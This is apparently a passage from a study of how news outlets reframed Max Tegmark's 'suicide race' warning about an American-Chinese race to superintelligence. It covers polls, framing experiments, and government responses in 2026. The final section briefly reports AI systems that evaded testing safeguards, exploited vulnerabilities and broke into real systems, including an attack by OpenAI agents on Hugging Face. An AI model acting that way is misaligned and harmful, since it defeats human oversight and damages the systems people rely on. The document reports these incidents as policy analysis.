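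Blaze Media's own explanation, that the machines would enslave people, differs from the one Tegmark has published. In TIME he had compared humanity to a rhino species that people wiped out as a side effect of pursuing other goals. A machine with no use for people would not enslave them. But slavery suits an article presented as a way to halt "the AI overlords", and in both explanations the machines win.

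Blaze Media also kept the part of the argument most important to someone worried about China, quoting Tegmark as saying that neither country will compete for dominance "by doing something that's going to take away the power from both countries". The staff writer added a patriotic argument that America, "finally back on top" thanks to President Trump, would not want to lose control. This short quotation did less damage to the argument than AFP's longer one because it appeared next to the "But China" objection.

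Tegmark usually blames the competition more than the people competing, but in Beck's version the race continues because a few powerful men want it to. Beck said that many people in Silicon Valley want to meet a God of their own creation, and after hearing about China he was still worried about Sam Altman and others with unlimited money. His explanation is easier to be angry about, and it suggests that stopping those men would be enough.

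The host of Democracy Now! had also used the phrase without the contrast in 2023, when she reminded Tegmark of it before asking about Chinese regulation. The omission did no harm because he was in the studio and could explain that everybody might lose.

### Paraphrase back into an arms race

Tegmark told Euronews in Lisbon that the contest between countries was "not actually an arms race, to build AGI first, it's just a suicide race". Euronews headlined the article "Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race between the US and China" and, in the opening paragraph, described Tegmark as warning that "any geopolitical AI arms race would result in humanity's 'suicide race'".

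The words "result in" matter because they describe two stages, an arms race and then a catastrophe that may follow from it. A government could accept that description and still hope to win the arms race and stop before the catastrophe, or it could look for someone to calm things down. Tegmark thinks there is no such first stage, and that a country racing to AGI is already mistaken about the prize.

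The headline also misrepresents Tegmark's remedy, because it would probably lead readers to imagine Musk as a peacemaker between Washington and Beijing. Davies quotes Tegmark as saying that Musk had supported a proposed AI law in California, and that it would make a big difference if Trump listened to Musk more than to opponents of regulation. Tegmark hoped this would lead to American safety standards for American companies, introduced "not to appease China" but for the country's own reasons.

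A later section of the article, headed "An AI arms race", begins with the statement that "as well as a corporate AI race there is also an AI arms race", which it attributes to Tegmark. But in the quotation that follows, he said there was an arms race between companies within the United States, and that it was wrong to call the race between countries an arms race. Tegmark is partly to blame for the error, because a reporter who heard him use the term for one race might reasonably have applied it to both.

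Euronews printed his sentence about the suicide race in full, both in the text and as a large pull quote, and that sentence contradicts the headline.

A milder version of this treatment puts Tegmark in a story about who is ahead. After DeepSeek released its R1 model, the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, covered the competition between America and China. It described the advantages that advanced AI can bring in finance, cyberwarfare and weapons, and quoted China's ambition to lead the world by 2030. It then introduced Tegmark by saying that "the competition comes with risks". Many supporters of the race say the same, but Tegmark disagrees with them about whether there is anything to win.

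### Stories about something else

In TIME in April 2023, Tegmark called the race to superintelligence "probably a suicide race whose only winner is 'it.'" The technology website Futurism covered the article in *MIT Professor Compares Ignoring AGI to "Don't Look Up"*. Its writer, Harrison Dupré, retold the film's plot, explained that the asteroid stands for climate change, and applied the metaphor to AGI. She didn't mention the suicide race or China.

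Harrison Dupré had good reason to choose the film, since TIME had put it in the headline and Tegmark had built his article around it. She also quoted his closing lines, where he wrote that humanity is "racing toward a cliff" and that falling off "benefits nobody". But she presented humanity as a single runner who isn't paying attention, so a reader who agreed that the cliff was real could still ask what would happen if America slowed down and China didn't.

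She was also sceptical. She wrote that many experts doubt AGI will arrive soon or at all, and that a Microsoft study Tegmark relied on "reads more like marketing material". She found Yoshua Bengio's warning more compelling. Near the end she reported that many experts want a slowdown whether AGI is near or far, which is a case for Tegmark's remedy that doesn't depend on his main premise.

Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography lists Tegmark's 2023 TIME article, *Don't Look Up*, with an AI-generated abstract that keeps the phrase but drops his "probably". The abstract calls the race between nations "ultimately a suicide race benefiting only the resulting superintelligence".

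In September 2023, six months after the pause letter, The Guardian reported Tegmark's view that companies were in a "race to the bottom". The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"* then opened with the phrase, applying it to the race to create more powerful AI and citing intense competition between companies. The words are Tegmark's own, so the journalists did not soften them. But one government can stop a race to the bottom between companies by setting the same standards for all of them. The Decoder's story does not discuss what another country would do.

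That same month Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, asked Tegmark how to keep China, Russia and other countries from welcoming the giant data centres that a pause would drive out of the West. Tegmark said the problem was "overhyped" by lobbyists who wanted to derail regulation. "It doesn't matter whether you're American or Chinese once you're extinct," he said. He thought that once everyone realised an out-of-control superintelligence would kill them all, governments would negotiate as the Soviet Union and America had over nuclear war.

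This is the suicide race argument without the phrase, and Tegmark used a better image for it in that interview. He described people driving at full speed towards a cliff because there is a lot of money just beyond the edge. Many of the drivers believe that at the edge they will gain enough power to turn round and stop everyone behind them. Thick fog covers the cliff, so nobody knows exactly where the edge is. Unlike "suicide race", this image explains why a sensible person would enter, because the drivers expect to win and to see the edge in time.

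Albergotti's question-and-answer format left room for both the argument and objections to it. When Tegmark cited laboratories that handle dangerous viruses as a model for AI, Albergotti answered that there had been a lab leak anyway and that lots of people had died. Tegmark replied that this was a case for stronger rules, though it could equally be a case against relying on rules to contain something that must never escape.

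The October 2025 statement drew many news stories, most of them about the signatories. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) and Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* both named signatories in their headlines, and Gizmodo described the group as "ragtag". Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) named none in its headline, but it included pictures of Harry, Bannon and the rapper will.i.am.

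FLI had left the phrase out too, so these outlets can't fairly be blamed for omitting it. FLI's news was who had signed, and the headlines conveyed the remedy, a ban, more clearly than anything written about Lisbon.

The Associated Press had more space and an interview with Tegmark. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, wrote that the letter was "squarely aimed at tech giants" that were racing each other. Tegmark sympathized with chief executives who were "so stuck in this race to the bottom" that they felt unable to stop. He told O'Brien it was important to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the American government stepped in. The article doesn't quote the phrase "suicide race", though it would have served that purpose well. Tegmark seems not to have used it, or O'Brien left it out.

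A radio interview the following week shows how much the argument can change without anyone distorting it. The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) is an edited transcript of host Marco Werman's conversation with Tegmark. Werman asked why superintelligence was threatening, why companies wanted it, how it could become uncontrollable and whether people could just pull the plug. Tegmark answered that they might as well try to unplug a heat-seeking missile. He asked listeners to think of superintelligence as "a new robot species" rather than a technology like the internet.

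Werman never raised a race between countries in the published exchange. The only hint of one is the photograph above the transcript, which shows the DeepSeek and ChatGPT icons side by side on a phone in Beijing. Tegmark explained why executives carry on by saying they tell him privately that superintelligence is inevitable and "so dangerous that only I can do it safely". This is close to the reasoning behind the entente strategy, with a company in place of a coalition of democracies. A question about it could have led to the argument that the winner loses too.

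Some outlets left Tegmark out entirely. SiliconANGLE's *At Web Summit, cloud and chip providers maneuver for market share* (2024) had a section on fears about AI and quoted both men who had shared the stage with him. Wolf talked about small models for robots, and Thompson, at a session on publishing, said he worried most that AI would turn the web "to garbage". The article also included an actor from *The West Wing*, but not Tegmark's warning that AGI could end human control. The omission isn't very surprising, since the site's readers buy and sell cloud computing.

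### Dismissal

In March 2024, the commentary magazine Quillette marked the anniversary of the pause letter with *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition*, illustrated with a photograph of Tegmark on a dark stage. Below the headline, the magazine reminded readers that "just because we can imagine something terrible happening" doesn't mean it will.

That is true, and it would be a good reply to someone who argued from imagination alone. But Tegmark claimed that the terrible outcome was probable and gave reasons, chiefly that nobody has a trustworthy plan for alignment. To refute him, a critic would have to show that the chance is low, and even a low chance may be too high. In the two-country game, a one-in-ten chance was enough to make a mutual halt worth keeping.

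The Atlantic's coverage was harder to classify. Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, used "doomers", a slightly mocking word for people who expect AI to bring disaster. The magazine called them "more panicked" but also "harder to dismiss" in the line under the headline. Wong began with Nate Soares of MIRI, who doesn't save for retirement, in a passage copied to the forum Democratic Underground by the user Celerity (2025). This detail is a memorable sign that Soares means what he says. It also makes the story about how frightened these people are, and a reader can find the fear interesting without considering whether a country would gain by racing.

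In December 2025 the same magazine ran a less patient report by Alex Reisner from NeurIPS, a large AI research conference in San Diego. It opened with Tegmark, in a black leather jacket, explaining how to save the world from AI at a press briefing on an index that grades companies on safety. No company scored better than a C+. Reisner complained that public conversations about AI "are dominated by imagined" problems, although many developers think about tangible ones.

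Futurism retold the article in Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*, which left out Tegmark. Landymore used Bengio as his example of a researcher who warns about future deception by AI but neglects fake videos, the harm chatbots do to people's mental health, and the damage to artists. He also reported a speech in which the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked whether researchers were having the wrong nightmares. When someone in the audience told her that the immediate risks were already well known, she said she rarely saw anyone discuss them.

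Tawana Petty had made much the same objection directly to Tegmark in 2023. The objection is about attention, and it can be right even if superintelligence is dangerous. It counts against the suicide race claim only when combined with the further claim, which Landymore also reports, that AGI may never exist, because if nobody can build AGI, nobody can be destroyed by building it. Neither claim addresses what two governments should do if both believe AGI is possible and are spending heavily to get it.

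Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that current methods lead to AGI, dismissed the timeline. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he called a social media post by Tegmark "absurd" and "typical" of people who predict AGI very soon. He thought their projections were far too early. He didn't think they were foolish to want to slow down, but he complained that by shouting about imminent AGI they had helped to speed it up. Someone who agreed with him could still accept that a race to AGI would be suicidal, but think that today's companies are nowhere near the end of it.

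### Which parts of the frame survived

A frame, in Entman's sense, includes a problem, a cause, a judgment and a remedy. The key judgment in the "suicide race" frame is that nobody gains by coming first.

| Coverage | Problem | Cause | Who gains by coming first | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nextgov | AGI takes control | False hope of controlling it | Nobody | National standards, then a global push against AGI |
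| Malay Mail (AFP) | AGI dominates humans | Not explained | Nobody, by implication | Stiff regulation |
| Newsio (CNBC), opening | Beijing may lose its grip | Rivalry with America | Possibly China | None |
| Blaze Media | Humans become slaves | Ambitious billionaires | Neither country | Regulation and a petition |
| Davies, headline | An arms race | Rivalry between the US and China | Left open | Musk |
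| Harrison Dupré | AGI that nobody has aligned | Denial and money | Nobody | Slowing down |
| O'Brien | Superintelligence threatens people | Rivalry between companies | Left open | A ban |
| Landymore | Imagined dangers hide real ones | A taste for science fiction | Left open | Attention to present harms |

Journalists who disagreed about almost everything else reported that Tegmark wants regulation, safety standards or a halt. They were less likely to convey his judgment that the winner of the race loses too, especially in headlines and opening paragraphs. That judgment is the only part of his argument that answers the "But China" objection. A reader who hears that Tegmark wants America to regulate AI, but not that he thinks the winner loses, will probably assume he would let China win.

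Journalists differed most on the cause of the race. Nextgov's article stressed false hope, Beck ambition and O'Brien competition. Tegmark has given all three explanations at different times, and a journalist with a few hundred words has to choose among them.

### Why the phrase changed

Headline length doesn't explain why an editor who had to choose between "suicide race" and "arms race" kept "arms race", the term Tegmark had rejected. The two phrases are about the same length, and Web Summit fitted "suicide race" into a headline. The Euronews headline ran to sixteen words. Length may explain why the contrast between the terms so often disappeared, since a headline that denies one description and then supplies another is awkward to write and easy to misread.

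Familiarity explains that better, and there is some evidence for it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how ideas spread through American policy circles until policy centred on stopping China from reaching AGI first. It cites Axios reporters who said every background conversation they had with Joe Biden's senior officials "came back to China". Journalists get much of their news from such conversations. If sources talk about an arms race, journalists will tend to hear one in what Tegmark says, though no journalist or editor in these cases has explained the choice.

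According to Transformer, the ideas included the beliefs that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance. Tegmark holds the first two. A reporter who already knew the Washington version would find most of his argument familiar and might report the usual conclusion without noticing that his is the opposite.

Caution about the word "suicide" may also have played a part. Guidelines on reporting real suicides advise journalists to keep the word out of headlines, and some editors may apply that advice more widely. AFP, CNBC, Euronews, Nextgov and Blaze Media all printed the phrase in the text but not in the headline, which is consistent with this explanation. But editors could also have left it out of headlines because they thought readers wouldn't know what a suicide race was.

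By late 2025, talk of an AI bubble was also competing for attention. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes how it had "overwhelmed the discourse" over the previous six months, while OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed people who expected more. O'Brien's article reflects this mood. It has a section on whether worries about superintelligence feed the hype, and Tegmark conceded that "a ton of stuff" was overhyped but insisted that AI had still advanced faster than most people predicted. A journalist who suspects that the companies are exaggerating will ask whether they can build superintelligence before asking what would happen if they did.

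Tegmark also gave reporters many phrases to choose from, which probably made any one of them less likely to stick. In the talk Nextgov covered, he spoke of a suicide race, a "Hopium War", a digital species, "Team human", *WarGames* and Icarus, and the headline writer chose "Team human". He had earlier used an asteroid metaphor in TIME.

Whether Tegmark used the phrase seems to have depended mostly on the question he was asked. He called it a suicide race when Thompson asked about China. When TIME asked in 2023 for his biggest concern, he said that humanity might go extinct in the coming decades, and when Werman asked about the technology, Tegmark talked about a new species. He uses the phrase to answer people who want to beat China, and when nobody in the conversation wanted that, he usually talked about something else. Albergotti's interview is the exception, because he asked about China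 and Tegmark made the argument without using the phrase.

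## What effect the phrase has had on the public and on governments

People can believe that nobody would win the race to superintelligence without having heard Tegmark's phrase, and hearing it may not persuade anyone who disagrees. Governments can come to fear the race for other reasons, such as an accident. A poll showing support for slowing down, or a summit on superintelligence, is therefore weak evidence that the phrase has influenced the public or governments.

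### What Americans think about building superintelligence

FLI published a poll alongside its October 2025 statement. The communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description, given in the firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), that defined "Superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks" and named Meta and OpenAI among the companies that intend to build it. The description ended by saying that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

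| Position | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never build superhuman AI, or build it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 64% |
| Build it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 16% |
| Build it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Support slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI | 73% |
| Support an immediate pause until developers prove safety | 64% |
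| Call competing with other countries a good reason to build superhuman AI | 59% |
| Call possible human extinction a good reason not to build it | 66% |

In Hardin's press release, Tegmark summarized the poll as showing that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% who want it as quickly as possible and counted everyone else as an opponent. But about 11% of adults would let companies build it through normal business processes, which for these companies means racing. The pollsters classed another 16% as ambiguous, and about 4% fell into no group. The poll supports a figure of 64%, which is still a large majority.

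The press release also described the 5% as supporters of "the current status quo of unregulated development", but other answers in the same poll suggest there are more of them. Respondents could say whether they supported each of several approaches, including unrestricted development. Among people who knew least about what AI can do, 39% supported it. That group made up 15% of the sample, so its supporters of unrestricted development alone come to about 6% of all adults. Many of them also supported heavy regulation, which was the most popular approach in the group. Some respondents evidently agreed with whatever they read, which makes the 73% slightly less reliable too.

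The answers about competition matter most for the suicide race claim. If whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, competing with other countries is no reason to build it. Yet 59% of respondents called competition a good reason, slightly more than the 58% who said the same of ending disease, ageing and death. Since 66% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to build it, at least a quarter must have seen good reasons on both sides. These respondents see a race with both a prize and a terrible risk, roughly as Amodei does, so their answers are consistent.

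Respondents also doubted one of Tegmark's premises just after reading it. They had read in the description that many AI researchers expect the step from expert-level to superhuman AI to take perhaps only months or weeks, but few respondents thought it would happen quickly. Most (67%) expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, while 23% expected technical obstacles or governments to prevent it. People who would rather nobody built it, but are sure somebody will, may still want their own country to build it first.

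Other pollsters found less fear of extinction when they asked about it directly. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race. The gap between 37% and 66% probably comes from differences in the questions, since a person can consider extinction an excellent reason not to build something and still think it very unlikely.

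The AI Policy Institute, an American non-profit that wants slower AI development, did ask about China. In results TIME reported in July 2024, half of voters wanted America to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and strict testing, while 23% wanted America to build such AI as fast as possible to outpace China. Voters therefore opposed the entente strategy by about two to one, but the more popular answer assumed that America had a lead and could use it to stop everyone else. In a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9% preferred speed. That question asked respondents to accept slower development, but not to consider that China might get ahead as a result.

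A harder question would be whether America should stop even if China carries on. Tegmark wrote the phrase for people who would answer no, and none of these polls shows how many there are.

### Experiments on race and extinction wording

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the phrase "suicide race" changes people's minds. To find out, researchers would have to show the phrase to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. Polls measure what people already think.

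The closest experiment predates the phrase by several years. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe included it in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, published the next year as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. They told all respondents that an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning, with both countries spending billions on military AI. One group read nothing more, and each of the others read one further message: an argument for staying ahead of China, a warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or an appeal to common humanity. Zhang and Dafoe then asked how strongly respondents agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some of its advantage.

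Only the message warning of war had a statistically significant effect. People who read it agreed slightly less that America should invest more. In Kahneman and Tversky's disease experiment, by contrast, changing the wording shifted the result by 50 percentage points. But their subjects had never thought about the two programmes before, whereas most Americans already have a view of China.

This is mildly encouraging for Tegmark, since the only message that worked was the one about a disaster for both sides. But the match isn't close, because a war can have a winner and the message was about people fighting each other, not about losing control of a machine. The experiment also can't show how the words "arms race" affect people, because every group read them, including the control group.

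In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested warnings about extinction on 10,800 participants. People who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. This counts against part of Tawana Petty's objection, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. She also objected to where journalists and politicians spend their time, which the experiments don't show. Participants who grew more worried had not necessarily changed their minds about racing.

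*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looks at policies instead of slogans. It reports an experiment in seven countries, including China, in which respondents judged regulations with randomly varied features, which shows which rules people prefer. The same survey found that people who see AI as a high risk are more likely to want it regulated, while political ideology made no difference. A slogan that raised the perceived risk might therefore raise support for regulation on both left and right. But the link between perceived risk and support is only a correlation, and people who already favor regulation may be more likely to call a technology risky.

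The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland has a method that would suit Tegmark's claim better. In the summer of 2025 it gave 1,202 adults a briefing on proposals about AI, with the strongest arguments for and against them, after experts from each side had checked the text. A similar survey could present the "But China" objection to everyone and Tegmark's reply to only half of them. Researchers would also need to test the phrase separately from the explanation that usually comes with it, because the phrase may affect people differently when it appears alone, as in a headline.

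### Whether talk of a race helps to start one

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, researchers at Cambridge, argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that race rhetoric is dangerous even if no race exists. Politicians who think they are in a race have less patience for slow discussion of what AI is for and who should have a say. Race rhetoric can also start a real race, since a government that hears its rival promise to win has a reason to speed up. Developers might then neglect safety, and the rivalry might turn into armed conflict. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh recommended talking about AI as a shared project that could benefit every country.

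By 2025, American politicians and executives were routinely describing a contest with China for superintelligence. ÓhÉigeartaigh returned to the subject that year with *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which found little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence and warned that America could create a real race by acting as if one existed.

Neither paper measures how much politicians' statements speed anyone up. Zhang and Dafoe's weak results are a reason to doubt the argument as it applies to the public, but the argument is mainly about governments, which read each other's speeches for signs of what the other will do.

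"Suicide race" contains the word "race", which Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned about. The phrase implies that superintelligence is deadly, which gives a government a reason not to build it. It also implies that a rival is trying to build it first, which gives the government a reason to race. In the two-country game, with a 30% chance that superintelligence escapes control, a country should race only if it thinks its rival is at least 77% likely to race. With a 50% chance, the threshold rises to 90%.

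Suppose Washington starts out believing in the 30% danger and thinks China is 60% likely to race, so it holds back. If Tegmark's phrase only raises its estimate of China racing to 80%, Washington should now race too. If the phrase also raises its estimate of the danger to 50%, it should still hold back, because the greater danger pushes the threshold for racing above 80%. The phrase therefore undoes the harm of race talk for a listener who believes both "suicide" and "race", but repeats that harm for one who believes only "race". News stories that turned Tegmark's warning back into an arms race passed on only the "race" part.

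The phrase leaves out Tegmark's forecast that Beijing will restrain its own companies, but he usually adds it. The forecast makes a Chinese race effort seem less likely to listeners, and ÓhÉigeartaigh's evidence also suggests that China is less likely to race. Tegmark's "wisdom race", which puts China and America on the same side, is even closer to what Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh recommended. But he can't easily claim both that China has no reason to race and that the two countries are racing. It would be more accurate, though less effective as a slogan, to say that a race would be suicidal if they held one.

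### "Whoever wins AI wins"

On 13 September 2026, a reporter asked Donald Trump at the Irish Open, held at his golf resort in Doonbeg, whether the AI industry should slow down. Amodei had called for a slowdown the day before, and Musk and Altman had publicly agreed. Trump answered that America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He blamed unnamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen".

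Trump denies Tegmark's claim, mostly because they disagree on a factual question, how likely disaster is. In the game, a government that thinks disaster won't happen should race whatever its rival does, so Trump's policy follows from his estimate of the danger. Explaining the payoffs to him again, as Tegmark has proposed doing for world leaders generally, wouldn't change that policy.

Trump also suggested that winning would help to deal with the risks. Amodei's view is similar, since he wants democracies to use their lead to improve safety, but Trump showed no sign of wanting to do that. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that on 26 September, just after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump said America was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared the fears about AI to climate change and other "hoaxes". He said he would rather not work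 with China on the technology, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

The US and China had agreed to talk at the same summit. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House's announcement of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for each country to tell the other about incidents. The announcement didn't define "incident". Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, added that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

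"Super intelligence" in the dialogue's name is just Trump's new term for all AI, so the name is not evidence that Tegmark's subject had reached the top of both governments. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to the new term, but the Chinese government's English announcement called the same arrangement the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. For the months after September 2026, counting how often American officials say "superintelligence" will be a very misleading way to measure FLI's influence.

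The agreement to hold talks was also several months old. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) dates it to Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Xiao, who works on international security at Tsinghua University, thought it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without an official dialogue, given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents there had been.

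Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that the United States and China would next meet in Shenzhen. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the countries to keep competing for supremacy.

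Bessent's remarks reflect part of Tegmark's idea, because a government that wants human judgement in command has accepted that it might lose command, but they don't include his conclusion. An incident channel can keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but neither can use it to check whether the other has stopped building superintelligence, and neither has offered to stop. Before the summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) accurately wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the two countries "aren't ready to slow down" but had plenty to talk about.

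Tegmark had expected governments to restrain their own companies before they worked with each other. The US government began international talks first, while the president still refused to restrain American companies. His language hadn't changed by December, when he called the microchip the most powerful weapon in the world and said victory would go to whoever first achieved superiority in AI, according to Life.ru's *Трамп заявил о превосходстве США над Китаем в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

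### The leaders' call and FLI's responses

Other governments went further. On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Finland's president and 20 other leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They asked companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before release, and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI reached certain capability levels.

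The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, but nobody from the United States or China. They don't mention a race or superintelligence in their text, and they don't ask anyone to stop.

*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes how the appeal came together, partly by text message. In it, Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, says he heard the American president say that the only thing that mattered was beating China. Støre was plainly unhappy about this, but he didn't need Tegmark's argument. Norway isn't going to build superintelligence first. It would share in any catastrophe and might get little from an American or Chinese victory, so it has reason to want controls whether or not the winner loses too. The claim that the winner also loses matters to the countries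 that might win, the United States and China, and neither signed the appeal.

FLI responded twice within a week. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for slower development but wanted every country to license AI companies, make their executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt the most dangerous work, particularly on AI that improves itself. He said the companies "have already lost control of their products". Aguirre could point to things that had happened, while Tegmark's argument in 2023 was a forecast about a machine that didn't exist.

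FLI's policy director replied to the leaders' appeal four days later in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). He asked governments to invest in hardware verification, technology that could check how a country is using its chips, so that a future agreement could include both America and China. This request is sensible in an assurance game, and it goes beyond Tegmark's usual answer because it doesn't assume that Beijing will restrain itself.

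Both responses attack a "race-to-replace", in which companies compete to build AI that takes people's jobs and decisions, and neither uses "suicide race". The new phrase probably suits the wide coalition that FLI has been assembling since 2025, because a trade unionist or a pastor can oppose replacement without any view on game theory. But it doesn't help answer someone who asks what happens if China replaces people first. FLI had "suicide race" to answer that argument, but left it out in a week when the American president was giving China as his reason to press on and more heads of government than ever before were discussing control of AI.

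### The idea in the press of 2026

The belief that both countries could lose was common in news coverage that September. On 16 September CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reported analysts' fears that the two countries' race for supremacy could drive humanity "off a cliff". Tegmark had used the same image in TIME, but it is a common metaphor for disaster, so the analysts may not have got it from him. The remedy in the headline, that the two countries come to trust each other in time, is closer to an assurance game than to anything in his slogan.

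A few days later, Hyams (2026), a former chief executive of the jobs website Indeed, made a related case in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, arguing that the two countries should treat safety as a shared priority and not race for dominance. At the UN Security Council, Amodei said that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it badly, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). That condition leaves open the possibility that a careful developer wins the race.

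The older term, "arms race", stayed in use through all this. Ghobrial (2026), in *AI arms race takes centre stage*, covered the summit as part of a contest for global dominance that no diplomatic ceremony could hide. Brookings used the "But China" objection as the title of an expert discussion, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026). Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, wrote in December that safety was becoming harder for China's industry to ignore, under a headline that presents even safety as a competition. Yet in another column Thorbecke hoped that talks would keep both sides "from racing in the dark toward a cliff". Journalists don't seem to feel they must choose between the two frames, and a reader of both columns could conclude that America should avoid the cliff and also beat China.

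### What else could explain the change

The leaders who signed the September appeal gave as their reasons AI systems that had evaded testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and broken into real systems, and warnings from scientists and executives that development was outpacing people's ability to manage it. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. Hyams mentions a string of similar reports just before the summit, and a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Aguirre had reason to credit his own institute, but he began his account of the week with a UN scientific panel that described current safeguards as "unravelling" after the Hugging Face attack.

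The timing fits that explanation better than the idea that the phrase was the cause. Tegmark used "suicide race" most often in late 2024, and eight months later the White House published a plan to win the race. Many governments began to call for control after the incidents of 2026, when AI had become much more capable and the head of a leading company was asking to slow down.

FLI could still have had an indirect effect. Years of warnings may have prepared politicians to see the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control rather than as one more security failure. The leaders used the word "control" in their title, but Bengio, Hinton, many others and the companies had been using it for years. The signatories attributed the warnings only to "leading scientists and executives", who may include Tegmark, since he is a scientist.
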